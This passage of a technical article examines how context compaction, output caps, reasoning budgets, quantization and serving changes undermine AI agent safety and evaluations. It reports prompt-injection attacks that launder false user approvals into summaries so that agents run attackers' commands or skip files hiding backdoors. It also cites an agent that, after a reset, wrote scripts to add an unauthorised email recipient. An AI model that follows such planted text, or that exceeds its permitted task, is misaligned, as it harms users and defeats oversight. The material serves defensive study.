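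Attacks tailored to each model worked much better, raising the violation rate on the five company policies to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude had not broken any rule under either fixed attack, so that result was little evidence of how it would handle a more determined attacker. Part of these rates comes from the amount of text, since a long document from the attacker that contained no explicit attempt to steer the summary led to rates of 40% for Claude and GLM and 85% for DeepSeek.

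Outside text can also enter a summary as if the user had written it. Each message in an agent's history normally has a label that shows whether it came from the user or from a tool. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine open-source coding agents to see whether a false approval in a document could end up in the summary as the user's own instruction. This happened in 87% to 100% of tests with the five agents that merge the conversation into plain text before summarising it, but never with the other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which store the source of each message as separate data.

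In one of the five programs, running in an isolated test environment, the false approval led the agent to execute the outsider's command in about half of the sessions. The agent never did so in otherwise identical sessions without the planted text. The rate fell to 20–40% when the window was full, as it normally would be before compaction. In the study, planted text could also steer an agent away from a particular file, which could hide a backdoor from a security review.

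Most of these tests used the programs' real summarising instructions with artificial conversations, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a company's own setup. The difference between the two groups of programs is still large enough to guide a choice between them. Developers could change the code of programs that merge the text so that outside text can't pass for the user's. They could instead compare everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user wrote. That check caught 77% of the false instructions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the genuine content. Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the history stopped only 13% to 25%.

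### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is pinning, in which the program stores the rule separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction. With pinned rules, Chen found no violations in any of the seven models, even under the two fixed attacks. A rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

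An attacker can still try to persuade the model that a pinned rule no longer applies. When recent text falsely claimed to come from the operator, violations rose from zero to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rule reduced violations only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes to a rule need a separate channel that outsiders can't write to.

Pinning works only if the program can identify the rules. A company can pin its own policies in advance, but users add new rules as they work. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any standing rule to a list, which the program appended to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the test rules, and agents with the list complied 93% to 96% of the time. Without the list, a summariser told to preserve all the user's rules had kept no more than 38%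 of them on the chats.

The extractor did worst on rules about actions, finding 83% of them in the chats. These include most of the rules that prevent damage. The test rules began with "for the rest of this session", which probably made them easier to spot than rules mentioned casually. The published procedure reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy in a document the agent opened. It also has no step for deleting a rule the user has withdrawn.

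Zerhoudi and colleagues' system sorts the agent's whole store of instructions and background knowledge. It keeps rules and procedures unchanged, shortens background facts and discards records of past events first. It then checks for missing rules and restores them, or marks the result as unsafe if they don't fit. After five compactions, 96% of the rules remained. The scoring method favors the system, because the program that chose what to keep also decided which sentences counted as rules, so losing a rule it had overlooked didn't lower the score.

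Rules stated as facts are especially easy to overlook. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out certain prescriptions without using a word like "never" or "must". When the researchers rewrote 50 safety rules as statements like this, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of them as rules. It recognised 90% when asked instead whether some action would become unsafe if the sentence were missing. About half of the safety sentences the researchers examined in US drug information were of this kind.

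Another possible fix is to compact earlier, but this may not help over a whole session. In Wang's tests, as many as 90% of rules survived when the session was 10,000 tokens long. But a program that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so about ten times as often as one that waits for 100,000. If a rule had an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would survive ten of them in 35% of sessions, about the same as the 36% for one late compaction in the table. The real figure could be higher, because a rule might be safer once it is in a short summary, but Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions. When Chen repeated compaction, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

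The program can also save the full history to a file, as the system in *Building an internal agent* does, so that the agent can look up what the summary left out. This helps when a fact is missing, because an agent that needs an invoice number will notice that it doesn't have one. It helps less when a prohibition is missing, because an agent that no longer has the instruction to wait for approval has no particular reason to search for it.

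### Enforcing permissions outside the model

All of these methods put the rule back into the model's context, but the model can still break it, as it did in 13 of Wang's 100 sessions. For actions that can do real damage, the program that carries out the agent's requests should enforce the rule. Yue wanted only suggestions, so an agent with read-only access to her inbox could have done the job. It might still have lost her instruction during compaction, but the email service would have rejected its attempts to delete anything.

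A program can enforce many company policies by checking each tool call before it is executed. Chen used the same kind of check afterwards to count violations, for example by looking at whether an email recipient was outside the company. A check for a $100 spending limit needs no language model and works the same way on the first step of a session and the thousandth.

*AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) recommends treating the first turn after a compaction or reset as a new session for permissions. The program should reload the task and its limits before it lets the agent use any tool, and developers should force a reset during testing to see what the agent does next. Zava cites an incident that OpenAI reported on 17 October 2026. After a mid-task reset, one of OpenAI's agents took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised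 recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Restoring the original task after the reset might have prevented this, and a check on recipients could have blocked the email if the agent had tried to send it.

Permissions can't enforce every rule. A program can stop an agent from opening a confidential folder, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has read a contract carefully enough. It also can't stop an agent from skipping a file during a code review if the agent chooses what to read. Dabirsiaghi also points out that almost all the coding agents he tested let users turn off approval requests, and that agents running overnight have nobody to ask. Such an agent could queue risky actions until someone is available. Yue's agent, for example, could have moved the emails it had selected for deletion to a separate folder for her to check in the morning.

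## What goes wrong when output or reasoning is capped?

An agent that still has all its rules can fail at the last step because it runs out of room for its answer. The model stops when it reaches the output cap, even in the middle of a word. The service returns a status field with the text, and a program that ignores this field may treat the fragment as a complete answer.

When a cap cuts output short, the damage depends on what is missing. For example, an agent might rewrite a firewall's rules so that the last rule blocks all traffic that no earlier rule allows. If the output stops just before that rule, the file may still be valid, and the firewall may let that traffic through. If a record of a contractor's temporary access is cut off before the expiry date, a program that fills in missing fields with defaults could make the access permanent.

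### A scan report that stops early

Suppose a program sends the settings of a company's 60 servers to a model every night. The model checks the servers in alphabetical order and writes one line for each problem it finds. The developer set the output cap to 4,000 tokens because the reports were short during testing.

One night, 35 servers have one problem each. The model uses 1,900 tokens of its 4,000-token limit for reasoning, and each problem takes 150 tokens to report. The remaining 2,100 tokens are enough for 14 problems, so the report omits 21 vulnerable servers. If the company's dashboard marks every server without a reported problem as safe, it will mark these 21 as safe too.

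Nobody can tell that the list is incomplete, because 14 problems is a plausible number. If the model had to write a line for every server, including those without problems, the program could count the lines and detect that some of the 60 were missing. JSON, a common format for structured data, can also expose a cutoff because it needs closing brackets, so an ordinary program rejects a JSON file that breaks off in the middle. Some programs repair such files by adding the brackets, which hides the cutoff.

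An attacker who controls a server whose name comes early in the alphabet could give it 20 trivial faults, which would fill the capped report before the model got to the server the attacker wanted to hide.

### Checking whether an answer is complete

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a response that reaches the cap has the status "incomplete", and a second field gives the reason. The status is the same if the context window fills up first. The guide's sample code checks both fields and handles a partial answer separately from an empty one.

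The status may not always be right. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer describes a response that stopped at a limit of 200 tokens but was marked as completed, with no reason given. This is a single report from September 2025, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. The program can easily add a second check by comparing the number of output tokens with the cap, or by asking the model to end with a fixed line and rejecting any answer without it.

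Some programs process an answer while the model is still generating it. The status showing whether the answer was cut off arrives only at the end, when the program may already have acted on the earlier part. This does little harm if the program only displays text, but a program that changes firewall rules should wait for the whole answer.

### When reasoning uses up the allowance

Reasoning counts toward the cap, so a model can reach the cap before it writes any of the answer. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. In one example in OpenAI's guide, a response uses 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 for reasoning and 162 for the answer. With a cap of 1,000, the customer would have received no answer and still paid for the input and the 1,000 output tokens.

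Developers have had trouble recognising this failure. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes a chat application that stalled on a question that needed complex reasoning. The team found the cause only after noticing that every stalled response had exactly 2,048 output tokens, a default limit. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer reports intermittent empty answers with no error message. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the limit helped, which suggests that reasoning had used up the available tokens, but the developer calls this only a working theory.

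OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer at first, then adjusting the number once the developer knows what typical requests need. A high cap doesn't add to the cost if the model finishes early. If it reaches a 25,000-token cap before finishing, the wasted output tokens cost $1.25 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price.

Models tend to reason longer about harder problems, so a fixed cap mostly cuts them off on the hardest ones. If a program reviews 1,000 files and gets no answer for 20 of them, those 20 probably include some of the most complicated code, where a vulnerability is easy to miss. A program that treats an empty answer as "no findings" can therefore skip some of the files that most need review.

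Lower reasoning effort leaves more room for the answer but can make a review worse. OpenAI lists security and code review among the uses for "xhigh", the highest effort setting in its guide. An output cap that works at one effort setting may be too small at another, so an unchanged program can start returning empty answers when a provider changes the default effort. Attackers can also prolong a model's reasoning.

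### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Output caps can also distort tests of what a model can do. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length.

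The models had to list every move and could generate up to 64,000 tokens. They solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once there were about eight disks. Near that point they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, even though most of the allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

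Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. He credits Claude Opus with most of the comment's writing. He pointed out that some answers were too long for the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. He also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but the researchers had counted every such case as a failure.

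Shojaee and colleagues removed both groups of puzzles from a revised version. Their main result for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't depend on those puzzles, because a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the cap. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models cut long answers short unnecessarily, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some incomplete lists of moves. But a list that stops early should be correct up to that point, and in the revised paper the first wrong move for eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

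Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were nearly always right in the few trials he ran, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 328,000. This shows that a model can have a correct method for a puzzle and still fail to write out the moves. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out the method itself, because such programs are probably in its training data, as Shojaee and colleagues reply.

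### What later tests found

Other researchers removed the length problem by asking for only a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position in each request and asked for the next few moves. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had two models make one move at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list at once, often because they got stuck in loops. This study ran each test only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

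*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a much better result from dividing the work even more finely. The system solved the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. It used a separate request for each move and repeated the request until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of the others. It also discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. If the required lead is three votes, each move takes at least three requests, so the full solution takes more than three million.

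| Test of the Tower of Hanoi | What the models had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | the full list of moves | almost no correct solutions from about 8 disks |
| Lawsen | a program that prints the moves | very high accuracy at 15 disks, few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | a few moves per request | failures from about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues | one move per tool call | failures at fewer disks than with a full list |
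| *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* | one move per request, chosen by vote | 20 disks without an error |

The River Crossing results hold up less well. Shojaee and colleagues found that their models mostly failed once the puzzle had three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the early failure was not common to all reasoning models. Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

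Researchers still disagree about why accuracy falls on long lists. In Shojaee's experiments, models did no better when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. The researchers took this as evidence that the models could not follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention build up over a long task until one changes a token. Supplying the method wouldn't prevent this, so their explanation also fits Shojaee's result.

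Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task, *c*, an error rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it becomes:

**accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))**

If a model gets 98% of 100-step tasks right, the formula predicts 62% accuracy at 200 steps, 22% at 400 and 6% at 800. Accuracy at 800 steps would still be 85% if each block of 100 steps had an independent 98% chance of success. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even when small errors build up gradually, and a good result on a short task is little evidence of how the model will do on one four times as long.

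Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the results well. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the prompt prescribed a method. The formula explains failures on long repetitive tasks much better than failures on an 11-move puzzle, where errors have little time to build up. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models tested.

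### Accuracy and the reasoning budget

More reasoning does help with some problems. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, giving both the same total number of tokens. An ordinary model could use its share for several short attempts, and one correct attempt was enough. The results differed with the difficulty of the puzzle:

- On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens.
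- On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were ahead.
- On hard puzzles, both failed at every budget tested.

The researchers also checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered during its reasoning. With up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then considered wrong ones, so later solutions were less accurate. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly as the reasoning continued. With eight or more disks, accuracy was close to zero throughout.

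Tests suggest that newer models also have such limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably improve it. The paper has some careless errors. For example, its program for marking a checkers puzzle accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

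Comparing accuracy and reasoning length across different questions has the same weakness as comparing the long and short bug-fixing sessions: a hard question can cause both long reasoning and errors. A better test keeps the question the same and changes only the budget.

How a model uses its tokens can matter more than how many it has. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems that required long chains of exact steps. On the longest chains, accuracy collapsed when the models had to reason in text, but fell much less when they could write and run code. The same few lines of code can carry out ten steps or ten thousand, and the computer makes no copying mistakes.

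### What a failed security test shows

Security evaluators also have to set limits, because an agent could keep trying to break into a test network for days. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application and 500 for moving through the internal network afterwards. Each task also has a two-hour limit. The paper tests six combinations of agent program and model, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

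The time limit may matter more than the step limit. Two hours for 500 steps allows an average of 14.4 seconds per step, including the model's reasoning and tool use. An agent that needs 30 seconds per step completes only 240 steps, and a single thorough network scan can take several minutes. A slow connection to the model could therefore lower its score. A step limit also doesn't set the amount of computation, since one step may contain 200 reasoning tokens and another 20,000.

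A small budget can make very different models look the same. Suppose an attack has 20 stages and a capable agent needs 400,000 tokens for each. The whole attack takes 8 million tokens, so under a limit of 2 million the agent always stops after stage five. Its success rate is zero, the same as for an agent that can't complete the first stage. Evaluators could tell the two apart by counting completed stages, or by recording whether each run ended because it hit the limit or because the agent had nothing left to try.

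Evaluators can learn more by repeating the test at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score of zero at every budget is stronger evidence of a real limit, but that limit may apply only to one way of working. For example, models that failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks could write a program that solved it with 15.

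The number of attempts is part of the budget too. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, an evaluator who runs it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. (Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, a model may fail in the same way each time, and a hundred attempts may set off an alarm.)

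### Unequal budgets

Attackers can use all their tokens on one target, while defenders usually have to spread theirs across many systems. A company that uses 100 million tokens to check 1,000 systems has 100,000 for each. An attacker with 10 million tokens can use them all on one system, 100 times as many as the company used on it. The company's check may find nothing and the attacker may still get in, even if both use the same model.

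Attackers also benefit more than defenders from repeated attempts because they can easily tell when one has worked. A defender who asks a model ten times for a list of vulnerabilities gets ten different lists and has to check which entries are real. In Shojaee's comparison, the ordinary models had a similar advantage, since one correct attempt counted as a success no matter how many others were wrong.

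Defenders have the source code and can test a system before anyone else has access to it. When they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. They can also concentrate their budget on the systems that are exposed to the internet or hold the most valuable data. For those systems, a realistic test gives the model at least as many tokens, attempts and tools as a likely attacker could use.

That amount changes over time. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra achieved better results than earlier models in several evaluations with far fewer output tokens and at a lower estimated cost per task. If the same is true of attacks, a budget that was too small for last year's model may be enough for this year's. Test results therefore need to state both the budget and the model, and a company that judged a system safe because an attack failed has to repeat the test when a better or cheaper model appears.

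## How do savings on compute change the model that users get?

A model's test results may not apply to the version users get, because a provider can serve the same model in several ways. It can change the default reasoning effort, store the weights with less precision, send requests to differently configured servers, or drop part of a session to avoid processing it again. A company might test a model at high effort through the provider's programming interface (API), then give its staff a coding tool that runs the same model at medium effort. Someone who downloads the model may get a third version, with rounded weights that the developer never tested.

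### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all meant to save time or tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 started in February with high effort as the default, and it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its own tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic notified users in the program and let them reverse the change, but most kept the new default. On 7 April, after 34 days of complaints and design changes, Anthropic restored high effort as the default.

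The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, which keeps the reasons for its previous edits in context. After an hour, the cached prefill had expired and the next request would have to process the whole history again, so Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once, at that point. Because of a bug, the program removed it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

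Each deletion also changed the history, so the cache no longer matched and the server had to repeat work. This increased compute use, which the change was meant to reduce. Anthropic believes the repeated work is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it.

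The third change was an instruction added on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

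According to Anthropic, none of these changes affected the API. A company that tested Claude through the API in early April would have got normal results, while its developers used Claude Code with less reasoning and, in some sessions, without Claude's earlier reasoning. If a security review done in Claude Code on 1 April missed a flaw, either of the first two changes could have contributed, since both were in effect that day.

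Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the weights, which did not change, but Anthropic deliberately gave up some quality for speed when it lowered the default. It announced the change and expected most users to benefit.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

An earlier set of faults was in the servers, so it also affected API customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August 2025, when the company began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for the upcoming million-token context window. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

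About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had far more, because later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and had it running on all platforms by 18 September.

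A customer's test could easily have missed this fault. If each request has a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, a test of 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of never reaching one. If the service chooses a server once per session, a test that runs in a single session has a 99.2% chance of missing the fault.

The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was in the approximate search that the servers used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. A bug sometimes made this search return completely wrong tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An older workaround had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations that sometimes eliminated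 the most probable token. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time. The company has since switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

As in 2026, Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the statement is more credible because the company gives specific causes and dates.

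### Rounding the weights

A provider or user can save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. If the weights in a small group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the sixteen values are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart.

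| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.2 |
| Second weight | −0.561 | −0.559 | −0.6 |
| Third weight | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.1 |
| Sum for inputs 1, 0.5 and 2 | 0.2495 | 0.2500 | 0.1 |

The 4-bit sum is less than half the original. A real model adds up thousands of such products, and many errors cancel, so the model usually still chooses the same token. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a small error can change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

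A common 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per weight, including the numbers that record each group's range. In this format, the example model with 70 billion weights takes 39 GB instead of 140 GB and fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Decode is also faster because the chips read less data for each token. For many people with an ordinary laptop, a rounded copy is the only way to run a capable model without sending their data to a provider.

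### Code from rounded models

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits seems to do little harm to ordinary programming. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo, 2025) compared six older code models of 1.3 to 34 billion parameters with 4-bit copies made using AWQ, a method that protects the weights that most affect the output. Scores moved in both directions. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model fell from 64% to 58% on one set of Python tasks, but rose from 49% to 62% on a set of 53 Java tasks, a gain of about seven tasks.

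The study found no clear effect on security either. Across all its tests, an automatic code checker flagged five possible security problems in code from the original models and seven in code from the 4-bit copies. The study was unlikely to detect an effect because most of the tasks were short functions that left little room for vulnerabilities.

Results also depend on the rounding method. In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) tested six methods on two models with 7 billion parameters. Models rounded with AQLM matched or beat the originals, while those rounded with QuIP# lost the most accuracy, especially on complex prompts. Security ratings stayed stable throughout. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that rounded code models often performed better than the originals when prompts contained noise.

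Rounding can also make a model's recommendations of software packages less safe. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five sizes of a Qwen code model for commands to install packages in the Go programming language. On questions from the site Stack Overflow, rounding the smallest model to 4 bits raised the share of invented packages from 41% to 96%. Rounding the model with 7 billion parameters to 4 bits lowered that share from 34% to 10%, but among the real packages it recommended, the share with known vulnerabilities rose from 13% to 20%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little for most sizes.

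Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its web address did not respond, although some such packages can still be installed. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but this flaw is unlikely to explain a jump from 41% to 96%, since they used the same check on both versions.

### Refusals after rounding

A rounded copy can keep its apparent quality and lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, both popular 4-bit methods. In GGUF, a different family of formats, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in the 5-, 6- and 8-bit copies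 and in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit version.

The study's quality scores measured coherence and similarity to reference texts, so a stable score doesn't prove that a copy still answered questions correctly. But developers use such scores to approve rounded models, and would have approved these nine.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found changes in safety behaviour in both directions. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its 4-bit copy did so in 24.2%. In another test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The Llama copy also refused more harmless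 requests written in the same style, so it was not simply safer. The third model showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya recorded the rounding error of every weight and built copies with altered errors of the same size. When he shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise, the average change in behaviour was close to zero. When he reversed their sign, the estimated change reversed too, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. Behaviour therefore depends on the particular errors in a copy, not just on their size or the number of bits. With half the real error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

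Differences in rounding errors may explain why the two studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's test, another GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often than the original. The studies also used different prompts, so rounding errors may not be the only reason. Either way, a good result for one copy is weak evidence about a copy someone else made.

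At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant change in the rates, although the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. He recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit copy with the original. His study is limited because he was the only human judge and because he cut answers off at 128 tokens, often before it was clear whether the model would comply. For Qwen, the change was 19 points according to the human labels but 6 according to the automatic judge.

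Providers can round the key-value cache too. On the example server, an 8-bit cache would leave room for 23 requests of 131,072 tokens instead of 11. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often several models refused 320 harmful prompts with caches of different precision:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
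| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

The overall rates hardly change at 8 or 4 bits, but the responses to some individual prompts do. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral complied with about 19 of the 120 prompts it had refused before, and refused about 22 others that it had complied with. A company that relies on a model to refuse a particular request can't assume from a stable average that the model will still refuse it.

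None of these studies tested a leading hosted model. Their results are most relevant to companies that run small open-weight models themselves.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

A model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, even if the weights and settings stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The order can change with the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests.

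For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The lab set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always chose the most probable token, but it still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

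When the calculations didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. DeepSeek's V4 models already work this way, but customers of other services generally can't choose it.

Thinking Machines Lab did not test harmful requests, but the same effect can matter when a model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Security testers therefore need to try each request several times, even at temperature zero. Some faults may also appear only under load, as Anthropic's search bug did at certain batch sizes, so a test run when traffic is low may miss them.

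The same problem affects investigations. Suppose an agent deletes a database, and an investigator sends the recorded input to the same model again. If the agent now asks for permission first, that doesn't show that the record is wrong or was tampered with. An exact replay would need the same batch sizes at every step, which a customer can't know. The original output and tool calls are therefore better evidence than the result of repeating the request.

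### Rate limits, outages and smaller models

Without these savings, customers would pay more or reach their limits sooner. Most of the savings cause no measured loss. Continuous batching, for example, normally changes only the rounding. The harm in the Claude Code case came from one misjudged default, one bug and one badly tested instruction. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April, which compensated those whose allowance the bug had used up.

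When a customer reaches a limit or the service fails, the customer's program has to wait, stop or send the request elsewhere. Many programs could fall back automatically to a smaller model. The service would keep running and look the same, but its quality would change.

A company might use a model to search its logs for attacks in batches of 200,000 tokens. The lowest standard tier for GPT-6 Astra allows a million tokens a minute, enough to check five batches. If twelve arrive at once, seven go to the smaller model. If the large model detects 95% of attacks and the small one 70%, average detection is still almost 94% over a month in which 5% of batches go to the small model. In the minute when twelve arrive, it is 80%, and an attack can itself make the logs grow suddenly.

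The smaller model may also have a shorter context window, so it might reject an input that the larger model would accept, or lose part of it. If the switch happens just before compaction in a long agent session, the smaller model would write the summary. If that summary omits a safety rule, the omission can still affect the agent after the session switches back to the larger model.

A company can avoid some of this by using the same model from a second provider. According to Anthropic, customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds escaped two of the three faults of August 2025. The company still needs to test both services, because the same model name doesn't guarantee the same configuration. If its own program switches between them, the company can record which model answered, but if a hosted service does the switching, it depends on the provider to report that.

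For some tasks, a late answer is safer than one from a weaker model. For instance, a program that uses a model to approve risky tool calls can hold them until the usual model is available again. If the program lets calls through whenever the model doesn't respond, an attacker can get past the check just by waiting for an outage or causing one.

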